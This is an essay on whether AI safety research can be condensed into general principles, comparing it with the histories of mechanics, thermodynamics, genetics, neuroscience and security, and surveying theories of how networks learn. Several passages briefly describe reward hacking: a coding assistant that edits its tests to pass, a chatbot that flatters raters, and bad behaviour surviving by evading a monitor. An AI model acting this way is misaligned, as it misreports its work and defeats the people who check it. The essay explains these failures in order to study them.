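# Whether AI Safety Research Can Be Reduced to a Few General Principles

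## What it would mean to reduce AI safety research to a few principles

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Two of its main branches are alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained models. Both have produced thousands of separate findings, many of them about a single model. Parts of physics and biology have gone through consolidation, in which many separate findings are replaced by fewer, more general statements that imply them. Whether AI safety research can do the same is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a reduction.

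Two findings about CLIP, an image-recognition model from 2021, are a small example of such a reduction. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP, the small computing units of the network, that respond to both images and text. One statement covers both the mistake and the internal structure: CLIP uses some of the same machinery for a thing and its written name, so the name can stand in for the thing. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that ordinary reliability testing had not exposed this weakness. Once researchers knew about the neurons, they could easily explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

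The answer matters for safety because a principle, unlike a catalogue of findings, would cover cases that nobody has tested. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner with CLIP's weakness. Its makers could never test it on every image it might have to process.

### How a language model comes to work

Much current safety research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and train the network to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. Developers then train the network further on example conversations and on scores given to its answers by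 people, other models or automatic checks. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts it, and nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model answers.

Interpretability researchers describe the inside of a neural network in terms of activations, features and circuits. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input; "The bridge is in Paris" and "The bridge is in Rome" produce slightly different ones. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French, though the field has no agreed formal definition. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. For example, suppose a story mentions Inspector Marlow and the word "Inspector" appears again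 later. In many language models, one part attaches to each word a record of the word before it. Another part finds the word whose record is "Inspector", which is "Marlow", and makes "Marlow" the likely next word. Research that seeks causal steps of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability.

Alignment researchers often discuss proxies, the measurable objectives that developers train a system on in place of what they want. For example, a company may want a coding assistant that repairs faulty programs, but it can only score whether a program passes its tests. An assistant that edits the tests therefore gets the same full marks as one that repairs the fault.

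### Unification: fewer facts to take on trust

Physicists once had to accept several unrelated facts about gases, including the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, and Graham's law, which gives the speed of diffusion. The kinetic theory treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Both laws follow from it, as do, within limits, the amounts of heat needed to warm different gases. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that understanding grows when people have to accept fewer independent facts. On his account, deriving only one of these facts would have added nothing to understanding, because it would have replaced one brute fact with another.

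Counting facts is harder than it sounds. Anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's remedy was to count only statements that do not split into parts which scientists would have separate grounds for accepting. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept at a given time, and let K-card(A) be the smallest number of unsplittable statements equivalent to a set of laws A. A statement S then reduces A if

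K-card(A ∪ {S}) < K-card(A).

If four laws follow from the laws of mechanics, they no longer have to be assumed separately, so adding the laws of mechanics reduces the number of independent assumptions. Joining the four laws into one sentence with "and" still leaves four assumptions. By this standard, listing forty kinds of bad behaviour under the heading "misalignment" consolidates nothing.

Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's definition and proposed, first in 1981, to count arguments instead of facts. Kitcher (1989) restated the view in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, arguing that the best systematisation of what scientists believe uses the fewest patterns of derivation to reach the most conclusions. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling them. One line of such a pattern in genetics is "Organisms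 homozygous for A develop P", where A is replaced with the name of a gene variant that the organism has two copies of, and P with the name of a trait. Kitcher also wants the patterns to be stringent, because a pattern loose enough to yield any conclusion would explain nothing, even though it would unify everything.

That last condition matters in alignment. An obvious candidate for a pattern is that training rewards P, the developers want G, and P and G differ in some situation, so the system pursues P in that situation. If P is passing tests and G is repaired programs, the result is an assistant that edits its tests, and if P is the approval of human raters and G is true answers, the result is a chatbot that flatters people. The pattern is probably too loose to count as real unification unless researchers specify P beforehand, because somebody can find a P that fits after almost any failure.

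### Reduction to a lower level

"Reduce" has an older sense in philosophy, in which one science reduces to another. Millikan's simplest example in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) is the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂, and the rule then follows from chemistry.

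In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) hoped to reduce all of science to a few principles. On their definition, one theory reduces another if it explains every observation the other explains, lacks some of the other's terms, and is at least as well systematised, meaning that any extra complexity is matched by extra explanatory power. They arranged the sciences by the size of their objects, in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things, and social groups. Each level was to reduce to the one below. Because these reductions can be chained, psychology would eventually reduce to physics, although deriving one person's behaviour directly from particles would remain "hopelessly impractical".

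Oppenheim and Putnam also allowed each level only the vocabulary that scientists already use for it. Otherwise, one could invent a property called "Tran", that of being an atom of a transparent substance, and "explain" why water is transparent by noting that its atoms have Tran. In interpretability, calling some neurons "deception neurons" because they are active when a model deceives is almost as empty an explanation, unless researchers can also say what those neurons compute.

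The best-known objection to reduction is that the lower-level science may have no kind that matches what a higher-level law describes. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, took reduction to require "bridge laws". If a law of economics links S₁ to S₂, there must be physical kinds P₁ and P₂ that match them by law, and a physical law that links P₁ to P₂. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Fodor granted that every payment is a physical event, but a physical description of all possible payments would be a long list of very different alternatives, and no law of physics is about such a list. He suspected the same was true of psychology, since different nervous systems, or machines, might reach the same psychological end by different means.

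How serious Fodor's argument is depends on the standard a reduction has to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three: translating all the truths of a theory into the language of the lower one, deriving all its laws, and explaining all the observations it explains. Fodor's argument threatens translation and derivation. Oppenheim and Putnam asked for explanation, and a physicist could in principle explain wampum payments and cheque payments separately. Doing so would sacrifice simplicity, which counts against the reduction under Oppenheim and Putnam's own definition. For neural networks, the question is partly experimental. If two models deceive using different circuits, a general law about deception could hold for both without matching anything at the level of circuits.

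The physicist Philip Anderson raised a different objection in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. His examples were molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate, and nobody has observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of some 40 atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but to describe sugar a chemist needs the concept of fixed handedness, which has no use in describing the stationary state of ammonia. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, after they had all the laws they needed.

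Neural networks are an extreme case of what Anderson described. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part at will, yet still not understand the system. A list of billions of weights is enough to compute every output, but it is so unwieldy that it hardly meets Oppenheim and Putnam's demand for systematisation. Features and circuits are attempts to find usable levels of description between the weights and the outputs.

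### Shared terms and textbooks

A field can also condense in a more modest way, by agreeing on its vocabulary and explaining its results well enough that newcomers need not read everything. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) describes what happens when this work is left undone and accumulates as "research debt". Explaining an idea takes effort, and so does understanding a poor explanation. The more of this "interpretive labor" the writer does, the less is left for each reader. If N researchers all want to follow each other's work, each writes one explanation but has to understand N − 1. Each researcher's total effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. As N grows, most of that effort goes into understanding colleagues. Researchers then protect themselves by specialising, and the field fragments.

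Olah and Carter argue in their essay that one diligent textbook writer cannot refine a whole field's ideas, because refining an idea can take as much effort and insight as discovering it. They blame the shortage of such work mainly on a lack of support, because it has no career path and colleagues do not regard it as a real contribution. Alignment researchers recognised that their own field had this problem. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, has a topic page for such work, *Distillation & Pedagogy*, which Raemon last updated in 2020, and it quotes the essay at length.

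Good explanation sometimes leads to unification, since a clearer notation may reveal that two results are the same, but it doesn't always. Astronomy around 1680 had excellent teaching material and no agreed theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Isaac Newton learned orbital astronomy from a book by Thomas Streete and knew seven different methods of calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate. His theory of gravity then unified a great deal without reducing it to anything more basic. He offered no mechanism by which the Sun could pull on a planet, and critics held this against him for decades. Neural networks are the reverse case, since their parts are completely known but there is little unification. Success at explanation, unification or reduction is therefore weak evidence about the other two,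 and shared terms and textbooks alone do not amount to consolidation.

### Four tests, tried on Newton

A proposed principle of AI safety should compress known results, predict new ones, hold across models and help with a safety decision. Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws is a familiar success on which to try these tests. Kepler had found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its mean distance r from the Sun.

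Newton's *Principia* of 1687 derives Kepler's three laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws of motion and a pull towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. A force of any strength directed at a fixed centre makes a body sweep out equal areas in equal times. In a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration towards the centre is 4π²r/T², so if T² is proportional to r³, as Kepler's rule about periods states, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Conversely, an inverse-square force implies the rule. A body under such a force traces an ellipse or, if it moves fast enough, a parabola or hyperbola.

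Newton's laws of mechanics are an example of compression, because the same few laws cover Kepler's rules of planetary motion, falling stones and gases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kepler's rules were not established before Newton, and positions calculated from them could be off by a quarter of the Moon's width. Newton's theory implies that the rules are slightly false, because the planets also pull on one another. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem later asked how one can deduce a law from premises that the law contradicts. Newton could do this because he reasoned with approximations throughout, so if the premises nearly hold, the conclusion nearly holds too. A principle of AI safety might likewise correct some of the findings it explains.

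Compressing a subject into a few terms is easy and does not by itself show that those terms are its principles. Newton also tried to write a fluid's resistance to a moving body as a sum of separate terms in powers of the body's speed, one of them for the fluid's inertia. Balls dropped from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral fitted the inertial term well. But resistance does not divide into independent contributions from inertia and viscosity, and the approach, "merely a curve-fit", led no further.

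The theory of gravity made much better predictions. Halley's comet came back in 1758, as forecast, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But for more than fifty years, calculations from the theory gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, until better calculations around 1750 removed the discrepancy. A failed prediction can mean that the principle is wrong or that nobody has yet worked out its consequences correctly, and researchers in a young field will often be unable to tell which.

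The rules for areas and periods hold for the moons of Jupiter and Saturn as well as for the planets around the Sun, so Newton was not describing a peculiarity of one system. Similarly, an AI principle that holds across models would be one found in one company's language model that also holds in models with other designs, sizes and training data.

The safety test fits Newton least well, because nobody's safety depended on the shape of Mars's orbit. The nearest equivalent is that engineers now use his mechanics to choose a spacecraft's route before any craft has flown it. In AI, the decision might be whether to release a model or which safeguard to add. A principle can pass all the other tests and still not help with such decisions. For example, researchers can often forecast how much better a language model will predict text if they make it larger, but they can't tell from that forecast whether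 the larger model will edit the tests it is supposed to pass.

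## How other sciences condensed their knowledge

The theory of heat may be a closer precedent for AI safety than Newton's mechanics. Newton published his mechanics centuries before anyone launched a spacecraft, but with steam engines, as with AI, the machine came before the theory.

### Thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and for the next hundred years engineers improved it mostly by trial and error. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. But nobody knew how efficient an engine could possibly be, or whether some other vapour would work better than steam.

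The French engineer Sadi Carnot answered both questions in 1824. He considered an ideal engine that can run in either direction, producing work as heat passes from hot to cold, or using work to drive the heat back. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, it could run the ideal engine in reverse, restore all the heat to the hot side and still have work left over, which would be perpetual motion. So no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one, whatever its design or working fluid, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 26%.

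Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid whose total amount never changes. In the 1840s James Joule let falling weights turn a paddle in water and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repaired Carnot's argument by replacing his fluid with two laws: total energy stays the same, and heat does not pass unaided from a colder body to a hotter one. In 1865 Clausius gave the name "entropy" to the quantity that made the second law precise. The laws apply to far more than engines. Thomson's brother James worked out from Carnot's reasoning that pressure should lower the freezing point of water, which nobody had observed, and William confirmed it in the laboratory.

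Condensing thermodynamics into general laws took about forty years from Carnot's book and a hundred and fifty from Newcomen's engine. According to the essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, physicists knew the first and second laws by about 1870 but had not yet developed the other two in 1900, when steam engines were already fairly safe. Boilers killed people by bursting, and nobody can calculate the strength of a riveted seam from the laws of thermodynamics. The essay also reports an AI model's estimates of the work that went into steam safety between 1700 and 1900, which were 500 to 1,200 person-years for the science of thermodynamics and 10,000 to 20,000 for boiler inspection alone. These are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, most of the safety work consisted of inspecting individual boilers.

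### Evolution and genetics

Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859 without a workable account of heredity. Many biologists supposed that the traits of two parents blend in their child, like paint. Blending would halve the variation in a population every generation, so there would soon have been no differences left for selection to act on. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which hardly anyone noticed between 1866 and 1900, showed that hereditary factors do not blend. The effect of a factor can disappear in one generation and return intact in the next. At first this seemed to conflict with Darwin's theory, because Mendel's peas were either round or wrinkled, whereas the theory was about small differences in traits such as height. Biologists argued for nearly two decades about which kind of variation mattered.

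In 1918 R. A. Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors, each with a small effect, add up to smooth variation of Darwin's kind. The variable that joined the two theories was the frequency of a gene variant in a population. Call it p, and suppose that carriers of the variant leave 1 + s offspring for every one that other organisms leave. In the simplest case, where each organism has a single copy of the gene, the frequency in the next generation is

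p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + ps).

If a variant makes up a fraction p of a population and has a reproductive advantage s, its odds, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by 1 + s each generation. A variant with an advantage of only 1% therefore goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. By the 1940s, some eighty years after Darwin's book, biologists had used this reasoning to connect laboratory genetics with fossils, wild populations and the origin of species.

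The equation takes s as given. To learn why a variant is advantageous, biologists have to find out, case by case, which protein it alters and what that protein does in the growing organism. Embryology stayed largely outside the synthesis. Knowledge of gene regulation, the control of when genes are active, is still a catalogue of observations in many areas. *A dynamical perspective* describes abundant measurements on single cells but often no satisfying account of the regulatory networks behind them. A consolidated AI safety might look similar, with a general theory of which behaviours training favours and a separate investigation of how each model produces them.

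### Neuroscience

Neuroscientists have condensed their knowledge comparably well in one area, the behaviour of a single nerve fibre. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote down four equations for how a fibre's voltage changes as sodium and potassium ions cross its membrane. They fitted the equations to measurements on squid nerves held at fixed voltages, then calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2.

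No such theory covers what large networks of nerve cells compute. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* quotes the verdict that, despite thousands of articles a year, there has been "no major conceptual innovation" in the overall understanding of the brain for over half a century. It argues that this is because many new findings are speculative or redundant. These findings often replicate, but they do not lead anyone to revise the standard models.

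Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the common hope that more data will help. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied an object that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, accurately enough to simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. They treated the three games as an animal's behaviours.

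Engineering students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and then fetches the next. The part that adds consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful method would have recovered some of this.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped exactly one game because they belong to simple functions, such as adders, that only that game happened to need while starting. A researcher following the usual reasoning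 would wrongly conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors".

Other methods also produced results that looked like neuroscience. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular stimuli, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display directly helped set that brightness. Whole regions of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Another method tested statistically whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components,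 some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important to the chip's operation, but nobody could work out from them that it executes instructions.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is not a brain, that they applied the methods naively, and that they simulated only the start of each game. They also think disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. This is encouraging for interpretability, because researchers can give a neural network any input as often as they like, whereas it is very hard to get an animal to use only one function of its brain.

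*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers have already repeated some of neuroscience's mistakes. Researchers found units in image-recognition networks that respond to recognisable objects, and learned only later that this selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters for the task. Disabling part of a system can also mislead researchers. When experimenters briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down, but when they destroy the region, the song recovers. The brief silencing also disturbs other regions that the song depends on. Language models, too, partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, a part that moves information between words.

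### Computer security

Computer security has had general principles since the 1970s, and the catalogue of attacks has kept growing anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave designers eight rules:

- keep the mechanism simple;
- refuse access unless a rule grants it;
- check every access;
- do not rely on keeping the design secret;
- where feasible, require two keys;
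- give each program and user only the privileges the job needs;
- let users share as few mechanisms as possible;
- make the protection easy to use correctly.

In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws. They attributed the difficulty to the need to prevent *all* unauthorised actions. A designer can test that a permitted action works, but cannot try every forbidden one.

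The rules have lasted quite well. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security, still taught from the original page. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that five of the eight were thriving. Simplicity had lost out because companies need new features to sell, and checking every access had become impractical in networks where firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each inspect only part of the traffic. Practitioners largely abandoned the later lists that two standards bodies drew up after the US National Research Council called for a standard set of principles in 1991. Of the four tests, the 1975 rules do best on helping with decisions and worst on prediction. Restricting privileges limits the damage a hijacked program can do, but no one can use the rule to predict which program attackers will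 hijack.

The usual explanation is that security researchers face opponents who adapt. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) set out this argument and reply to it in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Attackers study new defences, so a pattern in past attacks can disappear because defenders acted on it, whereas storms do not change in response to better bridges. For example, defenders commonly assumed that keeping malicious code out of a program would prevent the program from doing anything malicious. Researchers then showed that an attacker can produce malicious behaviour by stringing together fragments of the program's own legitimate code. The systems change too, and a finding about one company's browser may be false of another's, or of next month's version.

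Herley and van Oorschot reject the idea that any of this prevents security from being a science. They note that biology is a science even though pathogens evolve and most biologists make little use of laws of nature. They expect the search for physics-like laws of security to be fruitless, but they also blame some of the field's trouble on its own habits. In the late 1970s, experts began recommending digits and symbols in passwords, assuming that users would then choose random-looking strings. Hardly anyone checked this assumption for three decades, partly because systems stored passwords in scrambled form. When researchers finally did, they found it was false. Claims that a measure is necessary for security are even harder to correct, because refuting one would require a system known to be secure without that measure.

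Adaptive opponents are a strong reason to doubt generalisations about which attacks will occur. They are a weaker reason to doubt statements about what an attacker can achieve whatever they try, such as the rule about privileges, or cryptographic proofs that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem mathematicians believe to be hard. Even these proofs hold only for the attackers they allow for. Researchers were able to break a version of SSH, a system for secure connections between computers, that others had proved secure, because the proof ignored the different ways real programs report errors.

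AI developers face opponents of this sort when users try to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Training can have a similar effect without any opponent. If developers penalise all the bad behaviour that a monitor detects, the bad behaviour that remains is the kind it misses. But a model that misunderstands an instruction is not adapting to anyone's defences, so the argument is no reason to think that such failures lack general causes.

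### Large fields and the burden of knowledge

A field may also fail to consolidate because it publishes too much. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers understand new papers by relating them to famous ones, which pushes authors to write papers that fit with the famous ones. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none of them spreads through the whole field. Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and on the 1.8 billion citations among them.

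For each subject and year, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers with the next year's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the order had not changed. From the data, they predict a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. They also scored papers for disruption. The score is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. About 49% of papers had a positive score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

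Large fields are usually also old, and Chu and Evans cannot rule out that age is the real cause. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* controls for the calendar year and for differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, which is about as much as fifteen years of ageing and well under half of what the raw comparison suggests.

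Citations are a poor measure of consolidation. Every year since 1982, the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 description of how to measure protein with a dye, presumably because biologists use the method, yet Chu and Evans grant that the field has hardly been stagnant. A successful unification may receive few citations, since physicists use Newton's laws without citing the *Principia*. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* defines progress as accounting for more with relatively less theory, which is closer to consolidation than anything a citation count measures. Some evidence of narrowing does not depend on citations to famous papers. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect promising human genes even when they already have the technology to study them.

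Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that innovators have more to learn as knowledge accumulates, which would be true even if every new idea got a fair hearing. They can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists then need teams. Jones found all of these trends in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. The age at which people first patented something rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find ages for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. In technologies with more prior knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but inventors did not first patent at a later age.

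Consolidation should reduce how much students have to learn before they can do new research. A student who learns the laws of thermodynamics can skip the monthly reports on Cornish engines. How much this helps depends on how much old knowledge people can discard. In a discussion of *against the burden of knowledge*, an essay that disputes Jones's idea, one reader objected that physics students still learn Newton after Einstein, and that anyone with a better model has to master the current one to explain why theirs is better. Specialisation also makes consolidation harder, because someone who knows only one part of a field is unlikely to notice that a result in another part is the same as their own.

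### Which of the conditions for success do trained networks meet?

Carnot's and Mendel's successors studied things that stayed the same while they worked. Water freezes at the same temperature in Paris and Glasgow, and peas still breed as they did for Mendel. The weights of a finished network are at least as stable, but developers soon replace it with another that has a different design and different training. A general principle could still hold despite these changes. Engines changed constantly between 1712 and 1824, and Carnot's limit held for all of them because it did not depend on their design. A principle of AI safety would have to concern something that successive models share, such as training by gradient descent. Theorists who compare their work on learning to physics hope to find principles of this kind.

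These sciences also had quantities they could measure reliably. Joule got nearly the same figure for the heat produced by a given amount of work whether he stirred water, stirred mercury or rubbed iron against iron. Interpretability researchers can measure everything inside a network, but their conclusions often depend on the method. Activation patching, for instance, tests what part of a model does by copying that part's activations from one run into another, and Hu and colleagues note that the result can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the effect. Alignment is even harder to measure. Developers can measure a model's error in predicting text to several decimal places, but they have no comparable scale for how far it pursues what they intend.

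Finding the right variable was the hardest part. Engineers recorded coal and water for decades before Carnot singled out the two temperatures, and no instrument measures entropy directly. For neural networks, the candidates include neurons, features and circuits, and Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice among them as a hypothesis. They cite work in which a network's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed. If that is typical, the best variable probably describes what groups of parts do together, and a catalogue of individual parts would track the wrong variable, as the coal and water records did.

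All of these conditions come from famous successes, which are a selected sample. In 1867 William Thomson, who had helped to found thermodynamics, proposed that atoms are knotted rings of swirling ether and that different knots are different elements. The idea was attractive because rings in a frictionless fluid last for ever, as atoms seemed to, and the mathematics was interesting enough that his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait began to tabulate the possible knots. Physicists pursued it for about two decades but explained almost no chemistry with it. A historical estimate of AI safety's chances of being reduced to a few principles should include failures like Thomson's as well as successes like Carnot's.

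## Mathematical theories of how networks learn

Some theorists expect to find laws of training that, like Carnot's limit for engines, hold for any design. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they have in mind for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Just as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, learning mechanics would describe how training changes a network's weights. They want the theory to start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and state where it stops applying. They also hope it will give AI safety work rigorous foundations.

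The equations of training are easy to write down. The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The equations are hard to analyze because a large network has billions of weights that all influence one another.

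Simon and colleagues argue that simple regularities exist nonetheless. They cite five kinds of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws that measured quantities follow, rules for the settings engineers choose before training, and behaviour that very different networks share.

### Networks simple enough to solve

Theorists get a solvable network by removing everything except multiplication. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. Suppose it should learn to return its input, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

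da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal. So a² and b² always grow at the same rate, and a² − b² never changes. If training starts at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, this difference is always 2. Training ends when ab = 1, so the final values can be calculated without simulating the training. The only positive numbers that meet both conditions are a ≈ 1.554 and b ≈ 0.644.

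The conserved quantity comes from a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the gradient has no component along it. In physics, the general principle is Noether's theorem, which, for example, derives the conservation of energy from the laws of physics staying the same over time. Simon and colleagues describe similar conservation laws in realistic networks. In many of these networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any output, and the attention heads of language models have a symmetry under rotation. Real training breaks the conservation laws slightly because it takes finite steps. In the example, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step changes it from 2 to 1.99875.

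These laws are exact for gradient flow and hold for any training data, unlike most findings about networks. But they describe the network's weights, not the function it computes. For example, training from a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, and the resulting network computes the same function as the one with weights 1.554 and 0.644.

Larger linear networks do show something about behaviour. The relation between inputs and correct outputs can contain several independent patterns, some stronger than others. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitably prepared data and starting weights, a linear network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. In a network with two layers, the amount u learned of a pattern of strength s follows

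du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to what the network has already learned. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001, the network has half learned the strong pattern at time 1.04 and the weak one at time 3.45. At time 1.04, it has learned less than 1% of the weak pattern. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, though theorists have no unified explanation for this.

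### Infinitely wide networks

A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. When many neurons contribute to an output, small changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the output. If theorists let the width go to infinity in the most obvious way, the weights and activations hardly change during training, and the network becomes a model they can solve exactly. In this "lazy" training, the network fits its data but never forms new features.

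Dividing the network's output by a larger number forces the weights to move further to change the output by the same amount, and the network then learns features even at infinite width. Theorists call this "rich" training. Simon and colleagues demonstrate the effect by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. This scaling factor, chosen before training, can therefore determine whether a network has any learned features for interpretability researchers to find.

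The same analysis helps engineers choose the learning rate. A bad choice can ruin a training run, and trying many values on a very large model is too expensive. Under the usual conventions, the best rate also changes with width. A neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each input is about 1 in size. The starting weights are random, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. But a training step changes all the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects add up in proportion to n. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. If that is 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 1 with 1,000 inputs and by about 10 with 10,000. Dividing the learning rate in such layers by the width removes this difference.

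Together, these rules are called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. In an experiment with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual conventions but stayed nearly constant under µP. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow, cheap model and reuse it on a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended the rules to Adam and confirmed that settings transfer in translation, language modelling and image classification. This is the clearest case in which a prediction from learning mechanics has held across models and saved money. The theory is still incomplete. It describes what happens as width grows without limit, but the method works only because the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths, and theorists have only partly explained why they do.

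Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nobody could obtain any other way.

### Laws found by measurement

Scaling laws are the best-known measured regularities. Within a family of models, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the size of the network and the computing power used, so each tenfold increase brings a similar proportional improvement. Theorists have proposed several explanations, but none lets them reliably calculate the exponents, which set how fast the loss falls, without first training models.

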